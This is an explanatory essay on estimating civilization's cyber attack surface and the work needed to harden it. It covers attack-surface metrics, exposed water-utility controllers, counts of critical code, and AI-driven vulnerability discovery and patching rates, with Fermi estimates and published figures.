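# Estimating the size of civilization's attack surface and the work needed to harden it

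## What does it mean to measure a civilization's attack surface?

In computer security, the attack surface of a system is the set of points at which an attacker could enter, misuse or damage it. On a web server, every service that accepts connections from strangers is such a point. The term applies more loosely to a civilization, whose attack surface includes the software that banks and hospitals run, the small computers that open valves and breakers, and the companies that make DNA to order, since a customer could order something dangerous. Hardening means removing or closing these points before anyone attacks them.

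Some people who worry about advanced AI propose using current AI systems, which can already find and fix flaws in software, to do the hardening in the years before much more dangerous systems arrive. Before these tools existed, *Cyber Nano and AGI Risks* (2018) called trustworthy cybersecurity a prerequisite for its proposals to reduce the risks of nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* lists "harden the world against unmitigated AI" among the possible goals of an imaginary AI company, Magma. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), published by September 2026 in the military journal Small Wars Journal, also calls for hardening critical sectors.

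*Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from the think tank IFP, calls for spending $2.4 billion over three years on part of this work. Of that, $1.4 billion would go to finding and fixing flaws in open-source code, and $1 billion to AI tools for the people who run the networks of hospitals and utilities. It also reports that applying a critical security update to American hospital equipment takes an average of 491 days, so a single round of updates would take up 45% of the three years.

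So whether the plan is feasible depends on quantities: how many things need repair, how fast new ones appear and how fast anyone fixes them. The deadline matters too, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would by default leave no time for slow trial and error. (Some people doubt the plan at any speed: If Anyone Builds It's *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* holds that an AI able to overhaul the whole internet would almost surely be dangerous itself.)

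### Where the term comes from

*Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) traces the security term "attack surface" to a 2003 magazine article by Michael Howard of Microsoft. Howard listed 17 features of Windows that give attackers an opening, such as enabled guest accounts and open sockets (points where a program accepts network connections), and used them to compute a score for each of seven versions of Windows.

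Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, lengthened the list to 20 and explained why they counted openings rather than bugs. A bug count misses undiscovered bugs, perhaps including the one an attacker will use, and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a severe one. Windows Server 2003 scored much lower, and so better, than its predecessors. Turning on its web server barely changed the score, whereas doing so on Windows NT 4.0 raised it dramatically.

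Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, made the idea formal. Their method begins with a list of three kinds of resource:

- methods, the pieces of code that take in or send out data
- channels, such as network sockets
- data items, such as files that both the system and an attacker can touch

Each resource then gets a ratio, damage potential divided by effort. Damage potential for a piece of code depends on the privileges it runs with. Effort depends on the access rights that an attacker must first obtain. The attack surface measurement is three sums of these ratios:

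⟨ Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items ⟩

Invented scores can illustrate the weighting. Suppose code that runs with full administrator rights has a damage score of 5 and code with ordinary rights has a 1, while access without a login has an effort score of 1 and administrator-only access has a 5. A method that runs with full administrator rights and needs no login then contributes 5/1 = 5, and a method that runs with ordinary rights and is open only to administrators contributes 1/5 = 0.2. A plain count would treat the two as equal, which is why Manadhata and colleagues call plain counting misleading.

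They tried the method on two mail servers and two file-transfer programs, and checked its steps with a survey of twenty expert system administrators and an analysis of Microsoft's security bulletins. They intended the metric for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one program, and cautioned that a system's score does not show how many flaws it has. Manadhata and Wing (2011) later published the work in a journal as *An Attack Surface Metric*.

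Most people who use the phrase mean something vaguer. Theisen and colleagues reviewed 644 works that contain it and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The meanings in the rest fell into six groups. The glossary entry for *attack surface* from NIST, the US standards body, covers points on the boundary of a system, a component "or an environment", which is broad enough to include a country.

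### What changes when the system is a society

The 2003 and 2007 metrics are relative, and we have no second civilization to compare with ours. Howard and colleagues also assume that both systems face the same attackers in the same surroundings. Comparing our civilization with itself at two dates would break that assumption, because the attackers change between measurements. Manadhata and colleagues deliberately leave the attacker's skill out of "effort", but for anyone preparing for stronger AI, that skill is the main thing expected to change. As attackers become more skilled, a water plant can become easier to attack even if it adds no new devices.

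Listing the resources is also harder for a society than for a program, because a society has no source code to inspect. Even with source code, Manadhata and colleagues could find no tool to trace data automatically from one method to the next, so their figures are underestimates.

A civilization's attack surface is better written as a list of counts than as one number, because its parts have different units. An open socket and a DNA supplier that doesn't check orders are both points of attack, but their sum is meaningless. The formal metric is a reasonable precedent, since it consists of three separate sums and never adds methods to channels.

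Measuring a society's attack surface also requires defining damage more broadly, to include dry taps and untreated sewage. The 2007 measurements cover technical effects, such as an attacker gaining administrator rights. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) moves toward this broader definition by extending the metric to systems in which software controls physical equipment.

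A smaller attack surface isn't always safer. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which removes points of entry but doesn't necessarily improve security.

### Four counts at a water utility

Public figures about insecure infrastructure often conflate four different counts: the items that exist, the items that are exposed, the items with known flaws, and the items whose failure would matter. An item is exposed if an attacker can reach it, for instance from the public internet, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw in it. For a hypothetical small-town water utility with 60 networked devices, the first count would be 60.

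| Count | Invented utility | How someone would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Exist | 60 | Inventory of the site |
| Exposed | 5 | Scan from the internet |
| Known to be flawed | 20 | Match software versions against lists of published flaws |
| Failure would matter | 4 | Ask an engineer what each device does |

A headline could use any of these numbers. The smaller groups also aren't necessarily subsets of the larger ones. Most of the 20 flawed devices may be out of outsiders' reach, and the five exposed devices may have no known flaw. Anywhere from zero to four devices could be exposed, flawed and important all at once, and the table doesn't show how many are.

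Each count is unreliable for real water utilities. The United States has about 52,000 drinking water systems, and Krebs on Security (2021) reported an industry survey in which only 37.9% of utilities had identified all their networked IT assets. The survey is five years old, but it suggests that much of the sector lacked even a complete count of these assets.

Exposure is easier to measure from outside, though the results depend heavily on method. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that directly switch pumps and valves. *CISA Alert* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 2,945 US addresses whose responses identified them as equipment from one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation. The security firm Flare found 1,610 over the same period. Flare's analysis, *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026), explains why neither figure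 is a count of sites. Nineteen adjacent addresses in Georgia appeared to be one installation. Many addresses belong to cellular modems with a controller behind them, and some belong to decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Cheek estimates, with moderate confidence, that 1,600 to 2,100 distinct US installations are reachable at any moment.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) counts flaws using a passive check of 1,062 drinking water systems, each serving at least 50,000 people. Of these, 97 (9%) had critical or high-risk vulnerabilities, as The Record reported in *Many US water systems exposed to 'high-risk' vulnerabilities, watchdog finds*. The other 91% are not necessarily safe. In late July 2026 attackers reached exposed controllers at utilities in at least seven states and changed their network addresses and passwords, according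 to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding. Cheek points out that this required no software vulnerability, so there was nothing to patch; the controllers accepted commands from anyone who could reach them.

The harm a failure would cause is the hardest thing to measure remotely. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* describes how researchers found nearly 400 control screens for American water facilities on the public internet in October 2024. All ran the same software. Ninety-five required a login, 264 could be viewed but not controlled, and 40 could be fully controlled by anyone with a browser. Another screen in the article showed valves, pumps and temperature readings, but it belonged to a brewery. The FBI and EPA found that even when attackers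 reached controllers in 2026, the harm depended on what each device did and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

Weighting systems by the number of people they serve changes the result again. The 1,062 systems in the Inspector General's check are about 2% of the 52,000, but they serve more than 193 million people, so a program that secured only those systems would cover more than half the population.

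### Three standards of "hardened"

Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability as a gap between what a system was meant to do and what it does. The vulnerable behaviours are all the possible runs of the actual program that its designers did not intend. Their example is a program that should accept up to 512 characters of input and report an error for anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, a longer input can carry code that the machine executes.

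The lowest standard of hardening is patching known flaws. For example, someone finds a missing check, the maintainers add it, and users install the new version. This removes one flaw but leaves every undiscovered flaw in place.

A higher standard removes a whole class of flaws. Some programming languages check such lengths automatically throughout the program, a property called memory safety. Attackers then can't exploit a forgotten check anywhere in the code, even one nobody has discovered. Other kinds of mistake remain, such as a login page that accepts the wrong password.

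Formal verification, the highest standard, proves mathematically that every run of a program is one its specification allows, so the set of disallowed runs is empty. The proof does not show that the specification itself is safe. If the specification allows anyone on the network to change a pump's settings, the verified program will too.

The choice of standard changes what has to be counted. The work of patching grows with the number of known flaws, while the work of rewriting code or proving it correct grows with the amount of code, flawed or not. Some of the attack surface has little to do with faulty code. The remedy for the water controllers was to take them off the open internet, and the remedy for a careless DNA supplier is to check orders and customers.

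### Stock, inflow and repair rate

The stock is the number of items still to be fixed. Inflow is the number added per day, and the repair rate is the number fixed per day. If both rates hold steady, the time to finish is the stock divided by the difference between the repair rate and inflow.

The difference between the rate of repairs and the rate of new flaws can matter more than the number of existing flaws. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 10,000 flaws, with 10 new ones appearing and 15 being repaired each day. The total falls by 5 a day, so clearing it takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Raising repairs by a third, to 20 a day, would halve that time, while at 10 repairs a day the total would never fall.

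In practice, repair rates change over time. Among the water control screens that Censys found, 304 let strangers view or control them. Censys gave the list to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reported 24% secured after nine days and 58% by mid-November. By May 2025, Censys's scans found fewer than 20 left. Assuming the 24% is also a share of the 304, the rate was about eight repairs a day at first, then three or four, then roughly 0.6. At the initial rate, the work would have taken 38 days, but a few screens were still online after seven months. The easy cases probably went first, though Censys gives no breakdown.

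This case was well suited to measurement because Censys tracked the systems by a shared security certificate and could recognise one that had changed address. Usually researchers have only snapshots. Censys's count of exposed Rockwell equipment in the United States fell from 3,891 in April 2026 to 2,945 in July. The drop of 946 could reflect repairs, but Cheek notes that it could equally come from devices that connect intermittently, since about half the devices are not permanently reachable.

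A count of known software flaws can also rise when the code has not become worse, as when an AI finds a thousand old flaws. IFP worries that under its own proposal, AI discovery could simply enlarge the backlog unless patching gets faster.

### Fermi estimates

Where nobody has measured a quantity, one can still break it into factors that are easier to guess and multiply them. This is a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Here is one for the labour needed to take the exposed Rockwell equipment in the United States off the open internet:

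- 2,945 exposed addresses (measured by Censys)
- 1.52 addresses per installation (measured by Cheek, on a sample that was not random)
- 8 hours of work per installation (assumed)
- 1,800 working hours in a year (assumed)

The first two figures give about 1,900 installations. At 8 hours each, the work comes to between eight and nine person-years. The 8 hours are a guess, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the total would still be under 90 person-years, which is a small job for a country. An estimate like this can show both that a conclusion holds despite large errors in the inputs and which input should be measured more carefully.

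An estimate of a civilization's attack surface that multiplies several uncertain factors cannot support fine distinctions. If four factors are each uncertain by a factor of three, their product is uncertain by about a factor of nine when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 81 when they all go in the same direction. One published estimate of the cost of patching open-source software ranges from tens of millions of dollars to more than a hundred billion.

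A Fermi estimate can also be wrong because it leaves out a factor. The calculation above omits the time needed to find out who owns the equipment. Cheek found that most of the addresses belong to mobile carriers, with no public record of the organisation behind them, and thinks contractors probably installed many of the devices without the utility ever listing them. Finding the owner could easily take longer than the eight hours of work.

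## How much critical code is there, and how many flaws does it hold?

Programmers usually measure the size of software in lines of source code, the text that people or AI systems write and computers translate into instructions. Published figures range from about 40 million lines for the central part of one operating system to guesses of trillions for the whole world. Unlike most of the smaller figures, most of the larger ones are not based on actual counts.

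### Counting the lines

The Linux kernel, which manages memory, files and hardware for the Linux operating system, runs on machines from small embedded boards to supercomputers. It has roughly 32 to 43 million lines, depending on what is counted. For *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technology writer sk ran four counting tools on a pre-release version in June 2026. Counting every line of every file gives 43.2 million. Two tools that recognise programming languages both report about 42.6 million lines, of which about 32.4 million are code and the rest comments and blanks. A third, cloc, gives 40.4 million because by default it skips a type of file that describes hardware.

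About 28 million of the lines of code are in C or its header files. About 114,000 are in Rust, which, unlike C, is memory-safe.

A working system also needs the libraries and programs that run on top of the kernel. One guess circulating online is that the core of a Linux system has 250 million lines, but it came without a list of what the core includes. Debian (2025), a project that distributes Linux with a lot of other free software, reported 1,463,291,186 lines in 69,830 packages for the whole of its version 13. The kernel makes up about 3% of that. Hardly anyone would install all of Debian on one machine, so any single computer runs much less.

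Outsiders depend on what owners disclose about private code. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) puts US Department of Defense systems at "billions of lines" of old C or C++, but gives no counting method.

Guesses for the whole world range from hundreds of billions of lines to trillions. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from an archive that copies public source code in order to preserve it. In January Software Heritage (2026) reported 27 billion distinct source files from 421 million projects, and by March Software Heritage held 28 billion. These are files, though, and the archive keeps old versions, so a file that programmers have edited fifty times can count as fifty files. Here is a rough conversion into lines:

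- 27 billion distinct files (measured by Software Heritage)
- 10 stored versions of each file (assumed)
- 100 lines per file (assumed)

Dividing by the assumed number of versions and multiplying by the assumed lines per file gives 270 billion lines of current public code. Both assumptions are weak. Linux kernel files, for example, average about 480 lines. If the number of versions is between 3 and 30 and the file length is between 50 and 480 lines, the total is between 45 billion and 4.3 trillion lines. The archive therefore gives the guesses some support but doesn't narrow them much, and private code would add to the total.

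| Body of code | Lines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 7.2 | 43 million, of which 32 million are code | Count by sk |
| Core of a Linux system | 250 million | Online guess |
| Debian 13 | 1.46 billion | Count by Debian |
| US defence systems, old C and C++ only | "Billions" | MIT, no method given |
| Current public code, worldwide | 45 billion to 4.3 trillion | Calculated above from files held by Software Heritage |

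### Which code is critical

Most of the world's code doesn't need hardening, because much of it is abandoned experiments, copies and student exercises. One way to find the critical code is to count each piece's dependents, the programs that can't work without it. Suppose a banking app uses a networking library, which uses a small encryption library. The encryption library has one direct dependent and one indirect dependent, and a flaw in it could endanger both. A library with few direct dependents can therefore be critical if one of them is very popular.

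A criticality score combines the number of dependents with other signs of importance, such as how many people contribute to a project. A common form is a weighted average of logarithms:

score = Σ wᵢ · [log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + Tᵢ)] ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the project's value on one sign, Tᵢ is the value that earns full marks, and wᵢ is the weight. If full marks need 500,000 dependents and 5,000 contributors, and dependents count double, a hypothetical library with 50,000 dependents and 20 contributors scores 0.67. The same library with only 50 dependents scores 0.32. A thousandfold increase in dependents roughly doubles the score, so such scores are useful for ranking projects but don't show how much more one matters than another. Someone still has to decide where to cut off the list.

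Limiting the count to critical software can shrink it drastically. A 2026 scan of open-source software by the AI company Anthropic, the source of most of the flaw counts below, covered a little over 1,000 projects, or about one in 420,000 of those in the Software Heritage archive. The reduction is smaller when measured in lines, because important projects tend to be large. The average Debian package has about 21,000 lines, while the Linux kernel has 43 million. If we assume the average critical project has 100,000 lines, a thousand of them hold 100 million. That is about 7% of Debian and less than 0.04% of the 270 billion lines estimated above.

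Critical code can also be selected within a project. Leemhuis notes in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the kernel consists of drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware. According to sk, the drivers for AMD graphics chips alone take up 6.35 million lines, and much driver code runs only on machines with the matching hardware. A flaw in the AMD graphics drivers therefore poses little risk to a server without an AMD graphics chip.

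Public dependency records are of little help for private systems, but engineers can select critical code by its function. Hamed Okhravi of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told MIT that a fighter jet's flight-control algorithm or munition-handling logic might become memory-safe within, say, five years, and less important subsystems later.

Any of these lists will miss some critical code. Dependency counts come from public records, and a manufacturer that builds a library into a valve controller may not appear in them. A billing program that thirty water utilities use may have no dependents. Such programs used to have some protection because hardly anyone skilled enough to find their flaws thought it worth the time. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, credits this point to Adam Chlipala, who described most software as defended only by the scarcity of expert hours. AI that can find flaws with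 little expert time removes that defence. A list of critical projects is still a sensible guide to what to harden first, but the code left off it is less safe than it used to be.

### How fast the code is growing

Before AI systems wrote much code, researchers measured the growth of open-source software and got very different answers. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) found that the number of distinct public source files doubled about every 22 months. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) counted the lines that programmers added to open-source projects and found that additions peaked at about 184 million in April 2013 and later fell back to their 2005 level. Part of the disagreement may come from the units, since editing one line of a file creates a new distinct file in an archive but adds only one line of code.

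The best-known evidence of growth under AI coding comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In October 2025, GitHub began work on increasing its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its scale at the time (GitHub, 2026). The main reason it gave was the spread of agentic development, in which AI systems carry out programming tasks with limited supervision. The design target is for the load on GitHub's computers, which also includes automated tests and requests from other programs, so it doesn't mean the world will have thirty times as much code.

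GitHub's activity figures are also hard to convert into growth of code, because a commit (a saved set of changes) may add, alter or delete lines. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* reports 986 million commits in 2025. In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, put the rate at 275 million a week (quoted in Willison, 2026), which implies a fourteenfold increase in the rate of commits.

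That is probably too high, because the two figures may not count the same thing. GitHub's article uses "pushes" and "commits" interchangeably, although one push can carry many commits. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) gives 27.7 million public commits for a single week in autumn 2025, which already exceeds the average of 19 million a week that GitHub's annual figure implies for all of 2025. The public series is at least consistent, and it doubled in under six months, reaching 57.8 million a week by mid-March 2026. Only about 5% of the March commits were recorded as coming from AI coding tools, but programmers may have used AI for many of the others.

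Total activity on GitHub is a poor measure of how fast critical code grows, and the Linux kernel seems to have grown at its usual pace. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reported 40.06 million lines early that year and growth of around 400,000 lines every two months. The kernel reached 43.18 million lines in June 2026, which works out to about 370,000 every two months if both counts used the same method. The latest development cycle added more, about 563,000 lines, but one cycle isn't a trend. Linux has demanding reviewers and may be unusual, but it is an example of critical code growing much more slowly than activity on GitHub.

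### What the May 2026 scan found

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic also ran the model on the roughly 1,000 open-source projects mentioned above. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, gives the results.

| Stage | Flaws |
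|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among the checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a small part. The checkers reproduced each problem and then reassessed its severity. They rejected 165 candidates as false alarms. Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them, so overrated severity was more common than false alarms.

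Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates and projected nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. If the checked candidates were a random sample, the true number would probably be between roughly 3,700 and 4,000. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose them. If the checkers began with the most convincing candidates, the projection is too high.

It could also be too low, because the model rated the other 16,817 candidates medium or low and Anthropic reports no results from checking them. If 2% of them were in fact severe, that would add about 340 severe flaws.

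The partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software during the first month. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Outsiders can't yet check most of these findings because companies withhold the details until users have had time to install the fixes.

The number of flaws that the model missed doesn't appear anywhere in these results, and an estimate of the remaining work needs it.

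### Flaws per thousand lines

Flaw density, the number of flaws per thousand lines, provides a simple way to estimate the flaws in all code from those found in some of it. If auditors find 30 flaws in a program of 60,000 lines, the density is 0.5. Multiplying that density by the size of another program, in thousands of lines, gives an estimate of its number of flaws.

Anthropic did not publish the number of lines it scanned, so estimating the flaw density requires assuming a project size. For various assumed sizes, the table below shows the density implied by the projected 3,900 severe flaws across 1,000 projects, and the number of severe flaws all of Debian would contain at that density.

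| Average project size (assumed) | Severe flaws per thousand lines | Severe flaws in Debian at that density |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 lines, as in Debian | 0.19 | 270,000 |
| 100,000 lines | 0.039 | 57,000 |
| 500,000 lines | 0.0078 | 11,000 |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Nearly all of that spread would disappear if Anthropic reported the number of lines scanned.

Density also depends on what counts as a line. For the kernel, dividing by lines of code instead of all lines raises it by a third. Flaws are spread unevenly too. sk notes that much of the code for AMD chips is generated data that describes the hardware, and a thousand lines of it probably hold fewer flaws than a thousand lines that read untrusted files. The scanned projects don't represent Debian as a whole, because Anthropic picked them for their importance. Important projects may have fewer flaws because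 more people have examined them, or more flaws because they are complicated.

Above all, this is the density of flaws that one model found. A better search of the same lines would give a higher figure.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish they can't see, can also estimate the number of flaws in software, though with some difficulty. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked. For software, the method needs two independent searches of the same code.

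Suppose team A finds 60 flaws and team B finds 50, and 15 of these are the same. Team B found 15 of team A's 60, or 25%. If B is equally good at finding flaws that A missed, B's 50 must be about 25% of the total, which is therefore about 200:

total ≈ (60 × 50) / 15 = 200

The teams have found 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different flaws, so about 105 of the estimated 200 remain undiscovered. A smaller overlap would have implied a larger total. If the teams had found only 5 flaws in common, the estimated total would have been 600.

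The weak point is the assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, 50 of them easy to find and 950 hard. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team will find 59 flaws, and both teams will find about 32 of the same ones, nearly all easy. The formula then gives a total of about 107 instead of 1,000. The teams would conclude that they had found most of the flaws, while more than 900 remained.

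Two scans by the same AI model would probably find and miss similar things. Their overlap could therefore show whether the model had found nearly everything it could, but not how many flaws the program had. Comparing an AI scan with a human audit would be more informative, though the result is still best read as a minimum. Anthropic's May figures don't include the overlap between separate searches, so they can't support this kind of estimate.

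### Do flaws run out?

Removing 40 serious flaws from a program makes an attacker's job much harder if the program had 50, but makes almost no difference if it had 50,000. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that the second case might be the normal one, and that looking for flaws might then do more harm than good.

His argument begins with the cost of publishing a fix. The announcement tells attackers about the flaw at a time when many users haven't installed the fix, and the resulting attacks have some cost, C_pub. If malicious people had found the flaw first, there would also have been secret attacks, at an additional cost C_priv. If nobody else had ever found it, keeping quiet would have cost nothing. So disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only when

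p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the probability that someone else finds the same flaw. Rescorla assumes, generously to the other side, that this someone is always an attacker. To put invented numbers in, suppose secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if p exceeds 80%. But p can't be higher than the share of all flaws that people eventually find, and if the code is dense with flaws, that share is small.

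Rescorla then looked for signs that flaws were becoming scarcer. If searchers use up a fixed pool, the number of discoveries should fall as a program ages. The standard model that he used has the form

discoveries per unit of time = N × b × e^(−bt)

where N is the number of flaws at release, b is a constant for how easily people find them, and t is the program's age. He tested four operating systems against records in a public database, with 39 to 111 flaws for each system. None showed a statistically significant decline when he fitted trends to the data. He also sorted 1,391 flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them. Of the four years he examined, 1997 to 2000, only flaws from 1999 showed a clear fall in the rate of discovery.

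This evidence is weaker than it may sound. With so few flaws per program, a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed, and Rescorla claimed only that the data didn't rule out a constant rate. The number of people searching could also have changed. If it doubled while discoveries stayed level, each person was finding half as many on average, which would suggest flaws were running out.

In 2005, Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* with cleaner data on one system, OpenBSD 2.2. Its developers were unusually devoted to security, and he chose it as a case in which flaws were likely to run out. He traced each flaw through the source code to find when it was introduced and when it was fixed. Over 30 months, people had found 39 flaws dating from version 2.2 or earlier. Ozment fitted ten models to the monthly counts, and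 two matched the data acceptably. One estimated that about 4 flaws remained and the other about 11, which would mean that people had already found 79% to 91% of the total.

Ozment was cautious about this, since models without depletion might also have fit the data, and he had no measure of how hard people had searched. He later noted that his work with Stuart Schechter on a larger data set had found slower depletion that began later in the system's life, though the rate of reports in the old code still declined. One of the two models also estimated that every 100 fixes introduced about 15 new flaws. If that held for the projected 3,900 flaws in open-source projects, clearing them and the flaws introduced along the way would take about 4,600 fixes.

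Rescorla and Ozment also disagreed about rediscovery. When someone objected on a mailing list in 2004 that people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study. Ozment studied it by going through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and contacting the people credited in them. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or more independent finders.

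This figure covers only the time Microsoft spent preparing a patch, usually less than three months, which may be why it looks far too low to satisfy Rescorla's condition. If 7.7% of the remaining flaws were rediscovered every three months, about 62% would be rediscovered within three years. The true figure could be lower, because the easy flaws would be found first, or higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone who found a flaw.

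How long flaws survive before anyone finds them is another clue to how many remain. Rescorla cites a study by Chou and colleagues that put the average life of a bug in the Linux kernel at 1.8 years, but most of those bugs weren't security flaws, which are probably harder to notice. According to Ozment, the more optimistic of the curves that fit Rescorla's full data set gave security flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years. At that rate, 44% of today's flaws would still be undiscovered after three years.

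Human searchers worked at these speeds two decades ago. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast with the new model. A tenfold increase would cut a half-life of 2.5 years to three months, and almost no flaws would be left after three years. This assumes that the model speeds up the discovery of every kind of flaw equally. If it finds some kinds quickly and can't find others at all, the rate of discovery will fall towards zero while the flaws it can't find remain.

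### Whether stronger models keep finding more

AI weakens Rescorla's case against looking for flaws, because it makes rediscovery more likely. Ozment listed the use of similar tools among the reasons different people find the same flaw, and an attacker and a defender with the same AI model have identical tools. Fixing the flaws the defender finds with it then removes many of those the attacker would have found, no matter how many remain that neither can find.

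Fixing the flaws that one model finds takes away much less from an attacker with a stronger model. The best 2026 evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. The difference between the models may not explain the whole increase, because the code had changed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But two versions' worth of new code is unlikely to have contained most of those flaws, so the weaker model had probably missed many of them.

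A cleaner test would be to scan the same code repeatedly with one model until it found almost nothing new, then switch to a stronger one. If the stronger model also found little, the code would probably have few flaws left that AI can discover. If it found thousands, the first model would have missed them because of its own limits. Anthropic's May figures can't show which case holds, because they don't separate first scans from repeats.

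The result would greatly affect the amount of work. If critical code held 100,000 serious flaws and today's best model could find 5,000 of them, fixing those 5,000 would remove only 5% of the flaws, but all the ones that an attacker with the same model could find. If the next model could find 50,000, defenders would have another 45,000 to fix, even if nobody had written any new code.

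## How fast is AI finding and fixing software flaws?

AI finds flaws in open-source software much faster than its maintainers fix them. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day to maintainers, who fixed about three a day. Companies that use AI on their own code have fixed flaws much faster, so the slow rate in open source is probably due more to people and organisation than to the AI.

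### From candidate to patch

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, beginning with the scan whose May results appear above. Each flaw starts as a candidate, which is a suspected vulnerability that no person has checked. By 2 November there were 37,966 candidates.

Anthropic passes some candidates to outside security firms for the same kind of check as in May, and the firms write a report for the maintainers on each flaw they confirm. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 of these reports and another 3,225 without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may include false alarms.

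In total, 680 projects had received 5,087 reports. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports and released fixes for 629. These fixes are upstream patches, which protect users only once installed.

Flaws are piling up at every stage. About 28,000 candidates were still unreviewed and unreported. Up to 4,147 flaws that the firms had confirmed were also unreported. Anthropic attributes this to limited capacity, though some of these flaws were already known or unlikely ever to be fixed. Of the flaws that had been reported, 4,458 had no known patch.

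Remediation coverage is the share of identified vulnerabilities that have been fixed. It was 12.4% of reported vulnerabilities, but falls to about 7% when confirmed but unreported ones are included.

Press reports in May said maintainers had patched only 97 flaws. Coopersmith (2026) confirms this in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoting the dashboard from 22 May, 164 days before the November count. The daily rates below are the increases between those dates divided by 164.

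| | 22 May | 2 November | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

Candidates grew much faster in the autumn than the averages show. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded totals of 26,153 candidates and 421 patches in early September. Candidates had therefore grown by about 30 a day over the summer, then by about 200 a day until November. Patches went from roughly 3 a day to 3.5. Some of the jump in candidates may come from Anthropic updating parts of its records in bulk, but a large increase in discovery did not bring many more fixes.

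### How reliable are the counts?

Some of the gap between reported and patched flaws exists because patches take time. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. By 2 November, even well-run projects would not yet have patched many of the flaws that it reported in October.

But delay can't explain most of it. Maintainers had received the first 1,596 reports more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 (61%) would still have no known patch. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If every report took two weeks, only about 300 would be waiting at any time (21 a day for 14 days). The average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers patched.

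Some of the 967 may not have been real flaws, because 1,129 of the first 1,596 reports had skipped the outside check. The firms rejected 5.8% of candidates, and at that rate about 65 of the unchecked reports would be wrong. The true share could be higher. Garrity recalls that Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and only one turned out to be a vulnerability. At that rate, about 900 of the unchecked reports would be wrong. But five reports from one project are a poor basis for an estimate, and Garrity also found that Anthropic had withdrawn only 9% of the findings in its public ledger. I trust the ledger more than the curl example, but a published count of the reports that maintainers reject would be better than either.

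Anthropic's count is also likely to miss some fixes, because maintainers can release a fix without announcing it. Anthropic then has to find it by using Claude to search for patches.

All these figures come from the company that makes the models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He didn't identify an error, but he objected that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Maintainers have patched another 532 flaws since 22 May, which weakens his complaint about patching.

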